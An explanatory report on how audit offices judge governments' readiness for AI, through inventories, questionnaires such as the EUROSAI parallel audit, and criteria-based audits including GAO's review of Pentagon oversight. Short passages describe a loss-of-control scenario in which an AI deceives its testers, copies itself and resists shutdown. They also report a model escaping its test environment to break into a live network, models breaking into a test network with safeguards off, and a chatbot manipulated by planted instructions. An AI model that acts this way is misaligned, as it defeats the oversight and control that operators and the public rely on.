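# Government audit offices and public agencies' readiness for advanced AI

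## What audit offices do, and two meanings of readiness

Almost every country has a supreme audit institution, which is independent of the government and examines how public bodies spend money and do their work. In the United States this is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reports to Congress. In the United Kingdom it is the National Audit Office (NAO), which reports to Parliament. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee then questions senior officials about the NAO's findings. Since about 2020, audit offices have also looked at how public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI). That work raises the harder question of whether audit offices could tell a legislature how well its government would cope with a serious AI emergency.

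The United States also has inspectors general, each an independent watchdog inside one department or agency. They answer to both the head of that agency and Congress, and their staff audit its programmes and investigate fraud and misconduct. An inspector general comes to know one agency well, while GAO can examine a question across the whole federal government.

Auditors of American federal, state and local programmes follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book. The current edition applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. The closest thing to a global set of standards comes from the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), the association of national audit offices. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) shows that these offices differ considerably. Some are courts, whose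 judges have authority over public officials and can issue binding decisions. GAO and the NAO, which are not courts, make recommendations and depend on legislators, the press and the agency's own leaders to act.

### Three types of audit

INTOSAI sorts public audits into three main types. Suppose an agency buys an AI system to answer letters from the public. A financial audit would check whether the agency's accounts are free of material misstatement through fraud or error, including whether they record the purchase correctly. A compliance audit would check whether the agency followed the procurement law, the budget and any government policy on AI. A performance audit, which the British call a value-for-money study, would assess whether the system answers letters well and at a reasonable cost, and if not, why not. A single audit can combine all three types.

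The types also differ in who does the measuring. In a financial audit, the agency draws up its own figures and the auditor tests them. In a performance audit, the auditor normally chooses the subject and the standard, then measures the agency directly. This gives the auditor much more freedom, but somebody has to decide what counts as good performance. Accountants have long agreed on what a balance sheet should contain, but there is no comparable agreement about what a well-prepared agency should have in place for an AI emergency.

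INTOSAI distinguishes reasonable assurance, which is high, from limited assurance, where the auditor reports only that nothing came to light to suggest a breach. It says no audit can give absolute assurance.

### A performance audit, step by step

A hypothetical benefits agency uses an AI system to sort claims into those to pay, those to refuse and those for staff to review more closely. The agency has no written AI incident plan, although a government directive requires one from every agency that uses AI in decisions about people. The plan must state who may switch the system off, whom the agency must notify and how staff will handle claims in the meantime.

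A law may require an audit, a legislative committee may ask for one, or the audit office may pick the topic itself. In this case, the office asks whether the agency could deal with a serious failure of its claims system. This is a broader question than whether a plan exists, which a compliance auditor could probably check in an afternoon.

**Criteria** are the standards against which the auditor compares what the agency does. One comes from the directive, which requires a plan. Because the auditor is assessing ability as well as paperwork, they add another from good practice, that staff should rehearse the plan once a year. INTOSAI allows criteria from laws, standards, sound principles and best practice if they are relevant, neutral and available to the report's readers. Still, the agency can dispute the need for rehearsals more easily than the need for a plan, because no one ordered it to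 hold them.

**Evidence.** The auditor asks for the plan and the agency cannot produce it. A plan may still exist, so the auditor searches the agency's files, interviews the head of IT security and the claims manager, and asks the weekend duty officer to show how to stop the system. The duty officer does not know how. GAO's *Requirements*, the part of the Yellow Book on evidence and findings, generally ranks direct observation above second-hand information, so the duty officer's inability to stop the system is strong evidence. A questionnaire on which the agency had ticked "incident arrangements in place" would be much weaker evidence. GAO treats survey answers as self-reported information, and auditors who rely on what officials tell them must find out what those officials did to check it.

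Before going further, the auditor discusses the preliminary results with the agency, as INTOSAI expects, to check that they are valid. Officials point to a general plan for computer outages. The auditor finds that it covers power cuts and broken servers but not a system that keeps running and gives wrong answers, so the gap remains.

**Finding.** The auditor now compares the condition (there is no AI incident plan) with the criteria (the directive requires one, and good practice requires rehearsals). *Conducting the Engagement*, another part of GAO's Yellow Book, distinguishes deficiencies in a control's design, implementation and operation. A missing control is a deficiency in design. If the agency had written a sound plan but never put it into use, the deficiency would be in implementation. If it had put the plan into use but assigned the off switch to a duty officer who lacked the authority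 to use it, the deficiency would be in operation. A badly designed control cannot operate effectively, but a well-designed one may still fail during an incident. An auditor who checks only that a document called "AI incident plan" exists has therefore tested very little of whether the control works.

The **cause** of the missing plan is that the IT security team and the claims team each assumed the other would write it. The auditor has to check that this explanation holds up against others, such as a staff shortage, because the remedy depends on the cause.

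**Effect.** Nothing has gone wrong yet, so the effect is only potential, but GAO accepts a potential effect as a reason for corrective action. The auditor can estimate its size. If the system decides 4,000 claims a day and nobody can stop it between Friday evening and Monday morning, about 10,000 decisions go out before anyone steps in. The auditor can only guess how likely such a weekend is. This is usually the case with rare and severe events, because there is no actual effect until the disaster happens.

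A good recommendation would be for the head of the agency to make one named official responsible for the plan, issue it within three months and rehearse it within six. Recommending only that the agency write a plan would fix the condition but not its cause.

**Agency reply.** The agency responds to the draft report and may accept all, part or none of the recommendation. GAO prints such written replies with its reports. Here the agency accepts the plan and the named official but calls the six-month rehearsal unrealistic.

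At the follow-up stage, the audit office checks what the agency has done. Agencies differ in how often they carry out audit recommendations, but in every case the auditor must obtain the plan, the official's name and the record of the rehearsal, and judge whether they close the gap. If they do not, INTOSAI's principles allow for a further report.

Many audits do much less than this. If the aim is only to establish the current state of something, GAO lets auditors report the condition and leave out cause and effect. *Audit Findings*, a lesson from Graduate School USA, which trains government auditors, calls the result a descriptive finding. A count of an agency's AI systems would be one. The lesson also describes a more ambitious kind, the impact finding, which compares results under some measure with an estimate of what would have happened without it. Few auditors ever have the chance to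 do this for an incident plan, because they would need a real crisis to compare with an estimate of how the same crisis would have gone without the plan.

### Ready to use AI, or prepared for harm from it

Suppose the benefits agency now does everything the auditor asked. Is it ready for AI?

Being "ready" for advanced AI can mean two things. Readiness to use AI means that an agency has the strategy, money, data, staff and controls to use AI well. Preparedness for AI harm means that government could prevent, detect, contain and recover from serious harm caused by AI, whoever runs the system. The second differs mainly because it covers AI beyond what agencies choose to use themselves, including systems used by criminals, foreign states and AI companies. An agency may learn about those systems only when something goes wrong.

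An auditor who examined the invented agency on both counts might come back with this:

| | Readiness to use AI | Preparedness for AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Trained to use and check the claims system | Nobody knows the signs of an AI-run attack |
| Data | Accurate and well documented | No offline copy of the payment records |
| Plans | Incident plan for the claims system | No way to pay people if the payment network fails |
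| Exercises | Yearly rehearsal of the switch-off | None with banks, police or the national cyber agency |

The agency scores well in the left column but badly in the right. If attackers took down the payment network the day before benefits were due, its well-run claims system would not help.

Conversely, a coastguard that uses no AI would come near the bottom of any ranking of readiness to use it. But if its crews keep paper charts and regularly practise working with the computers off, it may still be better prepared for an AI-run cyberattack than the benefits agency is. Improving one kind of readiness can even reduce the other. An agency that hands its claims work to AI and lets the clerks go becomes a more advanced user but loses the people who could have done the work by hand.

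The two meanings overlap. The incident plan in the audit above is a control on the agency's own AI, and it would help contain one kind of harm. But the directive covers only systems the agency uses, so an agency can comply fully without considering anyone else's systems.

It is also hard to assign responsibility for preparedness to any single agency. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined whether the US federal government as a whole could detect and respond to fast-moving national security threats from AI. Their recommendations include formal plans for specific scenarios, with triggers for activating each plan, regular drills, and a clearer division of responsibility among departments. They also noted that the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risk. An auditor could check for all of these things, but where the government has never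 promised them, the auditor has no directive to use as a criterion and has to argue from good practice.

### Three catastrophic scenarios

A catastrophic AI scenario is an event in which AI contributes to mass casualties or the failure of essential services, or in which AI systems act beyond human control on a large scale. Three scenarios cover most of what worries governments.

**Misuse for mass harm.** Somebody uses an AI model to help make a weapon that could kill very large numbers of people. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, users bypass the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to develop biological weapons. They report that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the US Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 that AI systems could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. His testimony was a forecast by a developer of such systems, not evidence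 that AI had already enabled such an attack.

**AI-run cyberattacks on essential services.** AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help, break into the networks behind hospitals, power, water or payments. Governments have their own test results on this risk. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the science department, tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. Its US counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models for national security risks and works with developers on standards. Unlike supreme audit institutions, both are part of the government, and they examine AI models rather than public bodies.

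On 1 December 2026 AISI published the result of its hardest test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The designers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. In April, AISI had reported the first model to pass a much easier test, an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve Zero Energy until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest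 cyber test in five hours* (2026).

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, no human team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The network belonged to a fictional research company, and a power station or hospital may be harder or easier to break into. Even so, AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what these models can do. For anyone who audits preparedness, the pace of improvement may matter more than the result, because a resilience plan that looked adequate in April faced more capable models by December.

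**Loss of control** occurs when AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop or reverse. Wasil and colleagues imagine a company that, under pressure from competitors, lets an AI system take over much of its AI research. The system improves quickly, learns to deceive its testers, and becomes able to copy itself elsewhere and resist shutdown.

Part of this has a precedent. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI model found previously unknown security flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. It calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models for others to download. Booz Allen sells cyber defence and has reason to stress the danger, but OpenAI also referred to the exploitation of Hugging Face that August, when it said that its then-unreleased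 Astra model had played no part. Under the definition above, such an escape becomes a loss of control if the operators cannot stop the model once they know about it, and neither account suggests that this happened.

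## Surveys and inventories of government AI use

The easiest way to find out how ready an agency is for AI is to ask it. Audit offices either tally the lists that agencies publish of their own AI systems or send out a questionnaire, so a small team can cover a whole government. But the agency supplies the facts, and the official who fills in the form may not know them, may interpret a question differently from other officials, or may prefer a flattering answer.

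### American inventories

An AI use case inventory is an agency's published list of the ways it uses or plans to use AI, such as answering staff questions with a chatbot or reading medical scans. A presidential order required US federal agencies to keep these inventories from December 2020, and Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. Agencies submit them each year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal spending and management. The inventories exclude classified and sensitive uses, and the Defense Department is exempt from some reporting rules.

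Many early inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), auditors reviewed the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies for the 2022 fiscal year. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and the other three reported none. Only about 200 of the uses were in operation. The auditors checked the entries against the official instructions and found complete information at five agencies and gaps or errors at 15. Some entries gave no stage of development, and two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI. GAO asked the 15 agencies to correct their inventories. The Department of Homeland Security responded with its 2023 inventory, but GAO found that it also had gaps.

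GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 11 agencies listed 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, rose from 32 to 282, or from about one in 18 of all uses to one in four. This time the auditors checked the lists for duplicate and missing entries and judged them reliable enough for a general overview. The 571 uses can't be compared with GAO's earlier figure of 1,200, which covered a different set of agencies.

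Definitions changed even within the same 11 agencies. The 2024 instructions clarified what counted as research and development, and officials at the Department of Energy and NASA said this was why their totals dropped. Without that change, the overall increase would presumably have been larger.

Of the 282 generative AI uses, 84 were only a documented need and agencies were still buying or building another 75, so more than half were not yet in use. The rest were being tested, in operation or already retired. About 61% of the 282 were for internal support, such as drafting and summarising documents. A count also gives every entry the same weight, whether the system helps 50 people write emails or helps decide who receives a benefit.

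OMB published its latest combined inventory on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105% since 2024, while *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives 69%. The rates differ because there are two published totals for 2024. Government Executive started from 1,757 uses, while PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives 2,133, which produces the lower rate. Reported uses rose substantially from either baseline, but anyone quoting a precise rate should state which baseline it uses.

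Brookings also notes that some offices are unsure what to report and in how much detail, and that the inventories do not cover AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Other gaps are deliberate. The Justice Department listed 315 entries for 2025, 188 of them active, and most of its deployed uses were for law enforcement. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the department acknowledged its list was incomplete because legal restrictions prevented it from sharing some information. The withheld information is likely to be more sensitive than the published entries.

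Inventories can omit an entire agency. The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no inventory for any year from 2021 to 2024 and released its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. That inventory listed seven uses, all at an early stage. Between 2021 and 2023, officials believed they had nothing to report, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*. They may have been right, but outsiders could not tell whether the SBA had no AI or had not reported it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the SBA set policies to make sure it complies in future.

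### The British questionnaire

In 2024 the National Audit Office published a survey of 89 government bodies, including the main departments and most of the larger bodies that work at arm's length from ministers. Of the 87 that replied, 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes, and 70% were piloting or planning it, typically for about four. The high response rate makes these percentages more reliable than most in this field. Bodies with no AI use to report are probably the most likely to ignore a questionnaire, so a survey with many missing replies may overstate how widely government uses AI.

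As well as collecting survey answers, the NAO examined the government's draft strategy for AI in the public sector and found that it had no overall owner, no funding and no implementation plan with performance measures. It also concluded that the government's controls on digital spending gave no assurance that anyone had dealt with the risks of AI. The bodies surveyed worried about inaccurate or biased outputs, privacy, data protection and cyber security.

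Those figures are now dated. The Public Accounts Committee followed up in March 2025 with its own report, *Use of AI in Government*. By then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had taken over responsibility for AI in the public sector. The committee was worried about the old technology underlying the AI projects. The department estimated that 28% of central government's computer systems were out of date in 2024.

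The committee also looked at the UK's nearest equivalent to the American inventories, a public register in which departments describe the algorithmic tools they use. The register had 33 records in January 2025. It was probably far from complete, because about 32 bodies (37% of 87) had already told the NAO that they had deployed AI, many of them for more than one purpose.

### Twelve audit offices and 92 questions

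The most detailed exercise of this kind is the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) by the European Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (EUROSAI). Twelve member audit offices, from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Switzerland, France, Italy, Poland, Slovakia, Romania, Albania, North Macedonia and Israel, each studied the same questions in their own country and compared the results. The State Comptroller of Israel (2026) coordinated the work, which ran from May 2024 to December 2025, and announced the final report on 30 March 2026.

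The offices chose nine topics by voting on a shared online form. They then turned the topics into yes-or-no, numerical and open questions. EUROSAI says there are "over 92" questions, but the printed list has exactly 92. The coordinators sorted the open answers under common labels to compare countries. A few questions were about the auditors' own opinions, such as which parts of an AI strategy matter most.

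Some audit offices could not get answers to every question, which is easy to overlook because EUROSAI mostly reports percentages. The table gives the number of countries behind some of the main percentages.

| Question | Countries answering yes | Countries that answered |
|---|---|---|
| Has the government approved a dedicated AI strategy? | 6 | 12 |
| Is there a separate budget for AI? | 5 | 11 |
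| Has the government published AI guidelines? | 5 | 10 |
| Must developers of public AI systems check for bias before launch? | 2 | 9 |
| Are cybersecurity rules and training mandatory for staff on AI projects? | 3 | 10 |
| Are there privacy rules specifically for AI? | 4 | 10 |
| Has the government surveyed AI use across its sectors? | 5 | 10 |
| Does industry have a shortage of AI experts? | 9 | 9 |

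With so few countries, one answer can change a percentage considerably. EUROSAI's chart shows dedicated strategies in 58% of countries, or seven of the 12, but the text beside it names only six with an approved strategy and describes Albania as still drafting one. On cybersecurity, the National Audit Office of Lithuania's *International audit* (2026) gives the result as 30% of countries, which is three of the ten that answered. Two countries did not answer, so the true figure for the group could be from three to five countries in 12.

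The most common barrier to AI in government was a lack of skilled people, which 11 of the 12 countries named. Eight countries named money, and eight named infrastructure. Every country that answered had a body responsible for overseeing AI rules, including those that had not yet published any guidelines.

The answers about results are harder to accept at face value, because 78% of governments reported that AI had raised productivity but only 44% had any mechanism for evaluating their AI projects. These percentages match seven and four governments out of nine. If the same nine answered both questions, at least three reported productivity gains without having a mechanism to evaluate their projects.

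### What the national reports add

EUROSAI reprints several of the participating offices' own reports, some only in summary. These reports are often more revealing than the combined figures, partly because they show how each office got its answers.

**Estonia** has a reputation for digital government and a public list of more than 130 AI systems. Its National Audit Office found that the responsible ministry had not updated the list for two to three years. The list still included systems that agencies had stopped using, and specialists the auditors interviewed doubted that several of the entries were AI. So the auditors asked 58 organisations directly, and 48 replied. Twenty had created AI systems, and together they had fewer than 30 in active use. The two counts do not cover exactly the same organisations, so errors in the list do not explain the whole gap, but the list still greatly overstated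 how much AI the Estonian government was using.

Latvia's State Audit Office surveyed 119 state institutions and received 83 replies. Of these, 17% said they were actively using AI, 22% planned to and 55% had no clear plan. 69% had no guidelines on using AI, and 40% had no risk management that covered it. The country had no shared understanding of what counts as AI, so the 17% figure is a little uncertain. The office set out to gather facts quickly and deliberately offered no conclusions or recommendations.

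**Lithuania's** auditors surveyed 163 public bodies and then collected more information from the 22 that said they were running AI projects. Eighteen of the 22 did not identify or assess the risks of AI in those projects. None carried out impact assessments or had a plan to reduce the risks. Several bodies said they considered the risks relevant but had no method for managing them.

One of the Lithuanian recommendations comes close to addressing preparedness for AI harm. The auditors asked the Ministry of National Defence to change the cybersecurity rules so that public bodies would have to consider AI as a threat in their risk assessments. By April 2026 the government had drawn up a plan for more AI computing capacity and begun training staff, according to the National Audit Office of Lithuania. The government had scheduled the change to cyber risk assessments, along with some infrastructure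 and data decisions, for 2028 to 2030. That is a long time to wait, given how quickly AI models improved at breaking into test networks in 2026.

*Artificial Intelligence – National Preparedness*, a study by **Israel's** State Comptroller, is mostly about whether Israel can remain a leading AI power. The auditors compared government decisions with what ministries had done, so the study is much stronger evidence than a questionnaire. In 2021 the government approved about 550 million shekels for a first phase. By the end of 2023 ministries had signed agreements for about 220 million, or 40%, and had used 30 million of the 270 million for high-performance computing. Six years after the prime minister ordered a national plan, the government had not approved one.

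The comptroller also cited international rankings, including the Tortoise index, which compares countries on AI investment, innovation and use. Israel fell from fifth to ninth place in the index between 2019 and 2024, although the index also grew from 62 countries to 83. The comptroller called for rules to protect the state and its citizens against misuse of AI, but the main findings concern budgets, researchers, computing power and a language model for Hebrew and Arabic. Fixing those problems would not by itself give a country a plan for emergencies such as an AI-run attack on its hospitals.

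**North Macedonia** shows why project counts can be a misleading measure of government AI use. A government fund supported 48 projects with AI elements between 2018 and 2023, at a cost of about €6.1 million, but none reached the public sector. In 2023 the government separately launched a digital assistant called ADA, which cost €150,000. A survey that year would have counted ADA as a success, but it no longer works, partly because nobody renewed the maintenance company's contract.

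### How much a yes or a no is worth

An agency that tells its auditor it has no AI guidelines is probably telling the truth, because the answer makes it look bad. This makes questionnaires quite good at finding missing plans. The Lithuanian finding that none of the 22 bodies had a plan for reducing AI risks is therefore convincing, and a legislature could act on it without waiting for a deeper audit.

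A "yes" is much less informative. The invented benefits agency could truthfully have answered yes when asked whether it trained its AI staff in security, but that question would not have covered the duty officer who could not stop the claims system.

Self-reports can also show where AI has spread. All eight countries that answered EUROSAI's question about sectors reported AI projects, either in use or on the way, in finance and the economy. Six reported them in critical infrastructure such as transport and energy, which is relevant to planning for a serious AI failure. Only two reported AI projects in defence, but the low number may reflect secrecy as much as limited use.

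Trends are harder to establish, because figures from different years are comparable only if the same agencies report under the same definitions, and the American figures have rarely met that condition for long. A sudden rise may reflect new systems, agencies that have started reporting, or officials who have learned to recognise AI in software they already had.

An inventory could be very useful in an emergency. If a supplier discovered that its AI model, which dozens of agencies run, was leaking data or following an attacker's instructions, officials would need to know that day which agencies have it and whom to call. They could find this in a current list that gives the model, supplier and responsible person for each use. But the American inventories come out once a year, and Brookings found that some agencies give their uses no unique identifiers, so nobody can reliably follow a system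 from one year's list to the next.

Even a perfect inventory, though, would cover only the government's own AI.

### How many of the questions concern severe harm

EUROSAI describes its subject as governmental preparedness for AI. Counting how many of the 92 questions deal with severe incidents, attackers or loss of control is one way to test which kind of preparedness it means.

The coding rule is as follows. A question counts if its wording asks about at least one of these:

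- a harmful event involving AI, or the means to prevent, detect or recover from one
- people who attack AI systems, or who use AI to attack others
- AI systems acting outside their operators' control

Questions about cybersecurity count, because its purpose is to keep attackers out, but questions only about bias, privacy, legal liability or value for money do not. General questions that someone could choose to answer by discussing safety do not count either. The rule is lenient because it has no minimum severity, so questions about minor incidents also count.

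| Topic | Questions | Questions that count |
|---|---|---|
| National strategic plan | 19 | 0 |
| Government budgets | 7 | 0 |
| Infrastructure | 7 | 0 |
| Digital maturity | 12 | 0 |
| Regulatory guidelines | 19 | 0 |
| Information security | 5 | 3 |
| Government projects | 12 | 0 |
| Human capital | 8 | 0 |
| Natural language processing (software for the national language) | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **92** | **3** |

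The three questions that count are question 65, on mandatory cybersecurity rules and training for staff on AI projects; question 67, on the number of cybersecurity incidents linked to government AI projects in the past year; and question 69, on the main security risks in such projects and how governments reduce them. All three are limited to the government's own AI projects, so they don't cover whether a hospital or a payment network could withstand an attack by someone else's AI. None of the 92 questions is about loss of control.

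Some other questions are borderline. Question 53 asks how many AI projects have had a formal risk assessment, but only for ethical concerns such as bias and discrimination. Question 33 asks how many projects depend on outside companies to store and process data. That dependence would matter a great deal if a supplier failed, but the question does not ask what would happen then. Question 74, on monitoring and evaluation, is about whether projects have an impact and work effectively.

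A more lenient coder could add the six questions about the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), since one of those principles is "robustness, security and safety", and the three questions on an index of trustworthy AI. That would bring the total to 12, or 13% of the list. But a government can answer all nine extra questions by pointing to a strategy document, without describing anything it would do in an emergency.

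For comparison, three questions cover the country's position in international AI rankings and another three cover productivity gains. The Swiss audit office gives the parallel audit's original title as an examination of "preparedness for implementation of AI technology", and most of the questions suit that purpose well, so this balance is not a failing in the auditors' work. But a minister would be wrong to quote the results as evidence that a country is prepared for AI in the other sense.

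The answers to the three questions are also limited. On question 65, three of ten countries had mandatory rules and training. Seven countries answered question 69. Six of them named data leaks and unauthorised access among their main risks, four named cyberattacks, and three named tampering with data or with a system's outputs. Technical safeguards, such as encryption, access controls and monitoring, were the most common type, mentioned by four countries.

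Only six countries answered the question on incidents (question 67). Five reported none in the past year. The sixth reported one case, involving a chatbot that was not in live use. The chatbot had a weakness that could have let someone take it offline, and someone had tried to manipulate it with planted instructions. Staff fixed the problem.

Latvian institutions reported no AI incidents to their auditors, although 40% of the institutions had no risk management that covered AI. This could mean that no incidents occurred or that nobody was looking for them. To find out which, an auditor would have to go through the institutions' security logs and check whether their staff would have recognised an AI incident.

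## Audits of agencies against rules and good practice

Unlike a questionnaire, an audit against criteria requires the agency to produce evidence, which the auditors can reject. The audit's value depends on which criteria they choose and how hard they look for proof.

### Where the criteria come from

Laws and official instructions are the easiest criteria to defend. In September 2025 GAO listed 94 AI requirements that, as of that July, applied across the US federal government or affected all of it. The auditors drew them from five laws, six presidential orders and three memoranda by OMB, the White House budget office. They did not count rules that bind only one department, such as the Pentagon's own AI policies.

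Auditors can easily check whether an agency met its deadlines, which were 30 September 2025 for publishing an AI strategy and 29 December for updating its policies on data, cybersecurity and privacy. OMB's requirements to test AI before deploying it and to write an impact assessment for each "high-impact" use take more work to check. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights or safety. An auditor can see from a file that a test took place, but needs technical knowledge to judge whether the test conditions resembled those in which staff use the system.

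Not all of the 94 requirements are protections. The documents GAO searched include orders on speeding up permits for data centres and on exporting American AI.

Legal criteria can also disappear during an audit. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI placed more than 100 requirements on agencies, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. In September 2024, OMB issued instructions on buying AI, which it replaced in April 2025.

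Agencies have been slow to fix shortcomings that GAO found. In a 2023 audit of AI inventories and related duties, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Ten of the 19 agreed, but by July 2025 agencies had carried out only four of the recommendations.

Where the law sets no rules, auditors judge agencies against good practice. In June 2021 GAO published its AI Accountability Framework, which has four principles and 31 key practices for agencies that use AI, with instructions for their auditors. To develop the framework, GAO held a forum with experts from government, industry and non-profit organisations, reviewed the literature, and asked programme officials and other specialists to validate the practices.

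| Principle | Key practices | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 9 | Goals, responsibilities, staff and risk | Have a risk management plan specific to AI |
| Data | 8 | The data used to build and run the system | Document where the data came from |
| Performance | 9 | Whether the system and its parts do their job | Set procedures for human supervision |
| Monitoring | 5 | Whether the system stays reliable and useful | Decide how much the data and model may drift |

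Each practice comes with questions for the agency and procedures for the auditor. To check data security and privacy, for example, an auditor would read the agency's own assessments, see whether the test plans and results identify weaknesses, and find out how promptly staff corrected them.

None of the 31 practices mentions incident response or switching a system off. An auditor applying the framework to the invented benefits agency would have to raise its lack of an incident plan under risk management or human supervision.

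The framework also notes that an AI system can be a "black box" to auditors, either because nobody fully understands its inner workings or because the supplier keeps them secret. Participants in GAO's forum wanted outside assessors to receive test results, records of changes, and a copy of the model or its code. An agency that rents a commercial model over the internet usually has no code to give them. OMB now tells agencies in that position to use other methods, such as querying the system and observing its answers.

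OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* describes how GAO applied the framework to one system, a Department of Homeland Security tool that detects personal information so that staff do not share it unnecessarily. The auditors picked 11 of the 31 practices, at least one from each principle, to suit a tool at an early stage of use. They read the department's documents, interviewed its officials, and found that it had fully carried out four of the 11. The department had not documented the sources of the data behind the tool or assessed how reliable that data was, both of which are hard to reconstruct later.

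The UK National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) is newer and shorter. It is for audit and risk assurance committees, which oversee risk management inside British public bodies. It covers innovation, strategy, leadership and skills, data, security, pilot projects and turning a pilot into a full service. Most of the advice consists of questions a committee might ask, such as whether senior leaders understand AI well enough to make decisions about it, whether anyone has assessed AI-specific threats, and how the organisation will decide to stop a pilot.

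The guide is advisory, so a public body can ignore it without breaking any rule. But it sets out what the country's public auditor regards as good practice, so officials would struggle to call the same points unreasonable in a later audit.

The National Audit Office found that promised productivity gains had not yet produced substantial financial savings in government or business, because a few minutes saved on many tasks rarely add up to a useful block of time. This helps explain why so many governments in the European parallel audit reported productivity gains, since their staff may well have finished some tasks faster without saving the government any money.

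The British guide also covers the use of AI by outsiders, which GAO's 31 practices leave out. Public bodies may face surges of automated applications, fraud that is harder to detect, and cyberattacks that take criminals less time and effort. The guide tells committees to make sure that their organisations can anticipate, monitor and mitigate these risks. This is preparedness for AI harm in the sense used here, although the passage has no suggested questions of its own and does not cover catastrophes.

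### Responsible AI at the Pentagon

The US Defense Department has had AI rules for longer than most agencies, so GAO could check how far the department had put them into effect. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. In 2021 it set six tenets for "Responsible AI", its name for making AI safe and trustworthy, and in 2022 it divided the work into 64 tasks. A central office under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer writes the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies, which the department calls components, are supposed to apply it.

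A Senate committee asked for the audit, and GAO published it on 14 October 2026. Officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. The auditors surveyed ten components, including the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and Cyber Command, and asked each about one use. These uses included AI agents and software that recognises targets automatically.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports the main answers, which the auditors collected between June and August 2025.

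| Answers about ten AI uses | Components |
|---|---|
| Had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet | 10 |
| Had established, or begun to establish, oversight bodies in guidance | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| Expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs | 7 |
| Had identified operational risks | 6 |
| Had no requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

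The numbers are lower for questions about doing the work than for questions about setting up bodies, though with ten answers the differences are small. Three respondents did not know whether anyone would monitor the system's outputs after deployment. That may be worse than answering "no", because an official who knows monitoring is missing can ask for it.

In the last row, four respondents reported no requirements that matched the tenets. The other six could not necessarily point to one, since some may not have known whether any existed. Even the four might have had sensible safety requirements under another name.

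GAO warned that the ten uses cannot represent the whole department. They are fewer than 3% of the 378, and EconoTimes reported that officials thought the true total was probably higher. The components also reported on themselves, so this part of the audit has the same weakness as the questionnaires in the previous section.

The evidence about the central office is firmer. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. One of the ten was for an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation, which had moved the office further from the Secretary of Defense. According to the office's own records, 29 of the 64 tasks were incomplete in April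 2026, four years after the department had set them.

The department also has a council where components can discuss Responsible AI problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities, including work on a set of tools for generative AI. During that time, four components had problems they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight arrangements and had trouble finding out what others had done. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter defining who does what and how often it should meet, and GAO concluded that it could stop meeting again.

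More meetings would not have solved some of the components' difficulties. The Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force reported that suppliers would not reveal enough about the data and algorithms in their models.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both by email. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI staff and collaboration that were still open.

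The meaning of the audit's main criterion changed while the audit was in progress. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense issued a strategy that called for an "AI first" force. Under that strategy, Responsible AI includes using models free from supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The components had answered GAO's survey the previous summer, under the earlier definition. A future auditor who asks whether they follow Responsible AI will be asking a partly different question, so a better score might reflect the new definition.

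### How agencies buy AI

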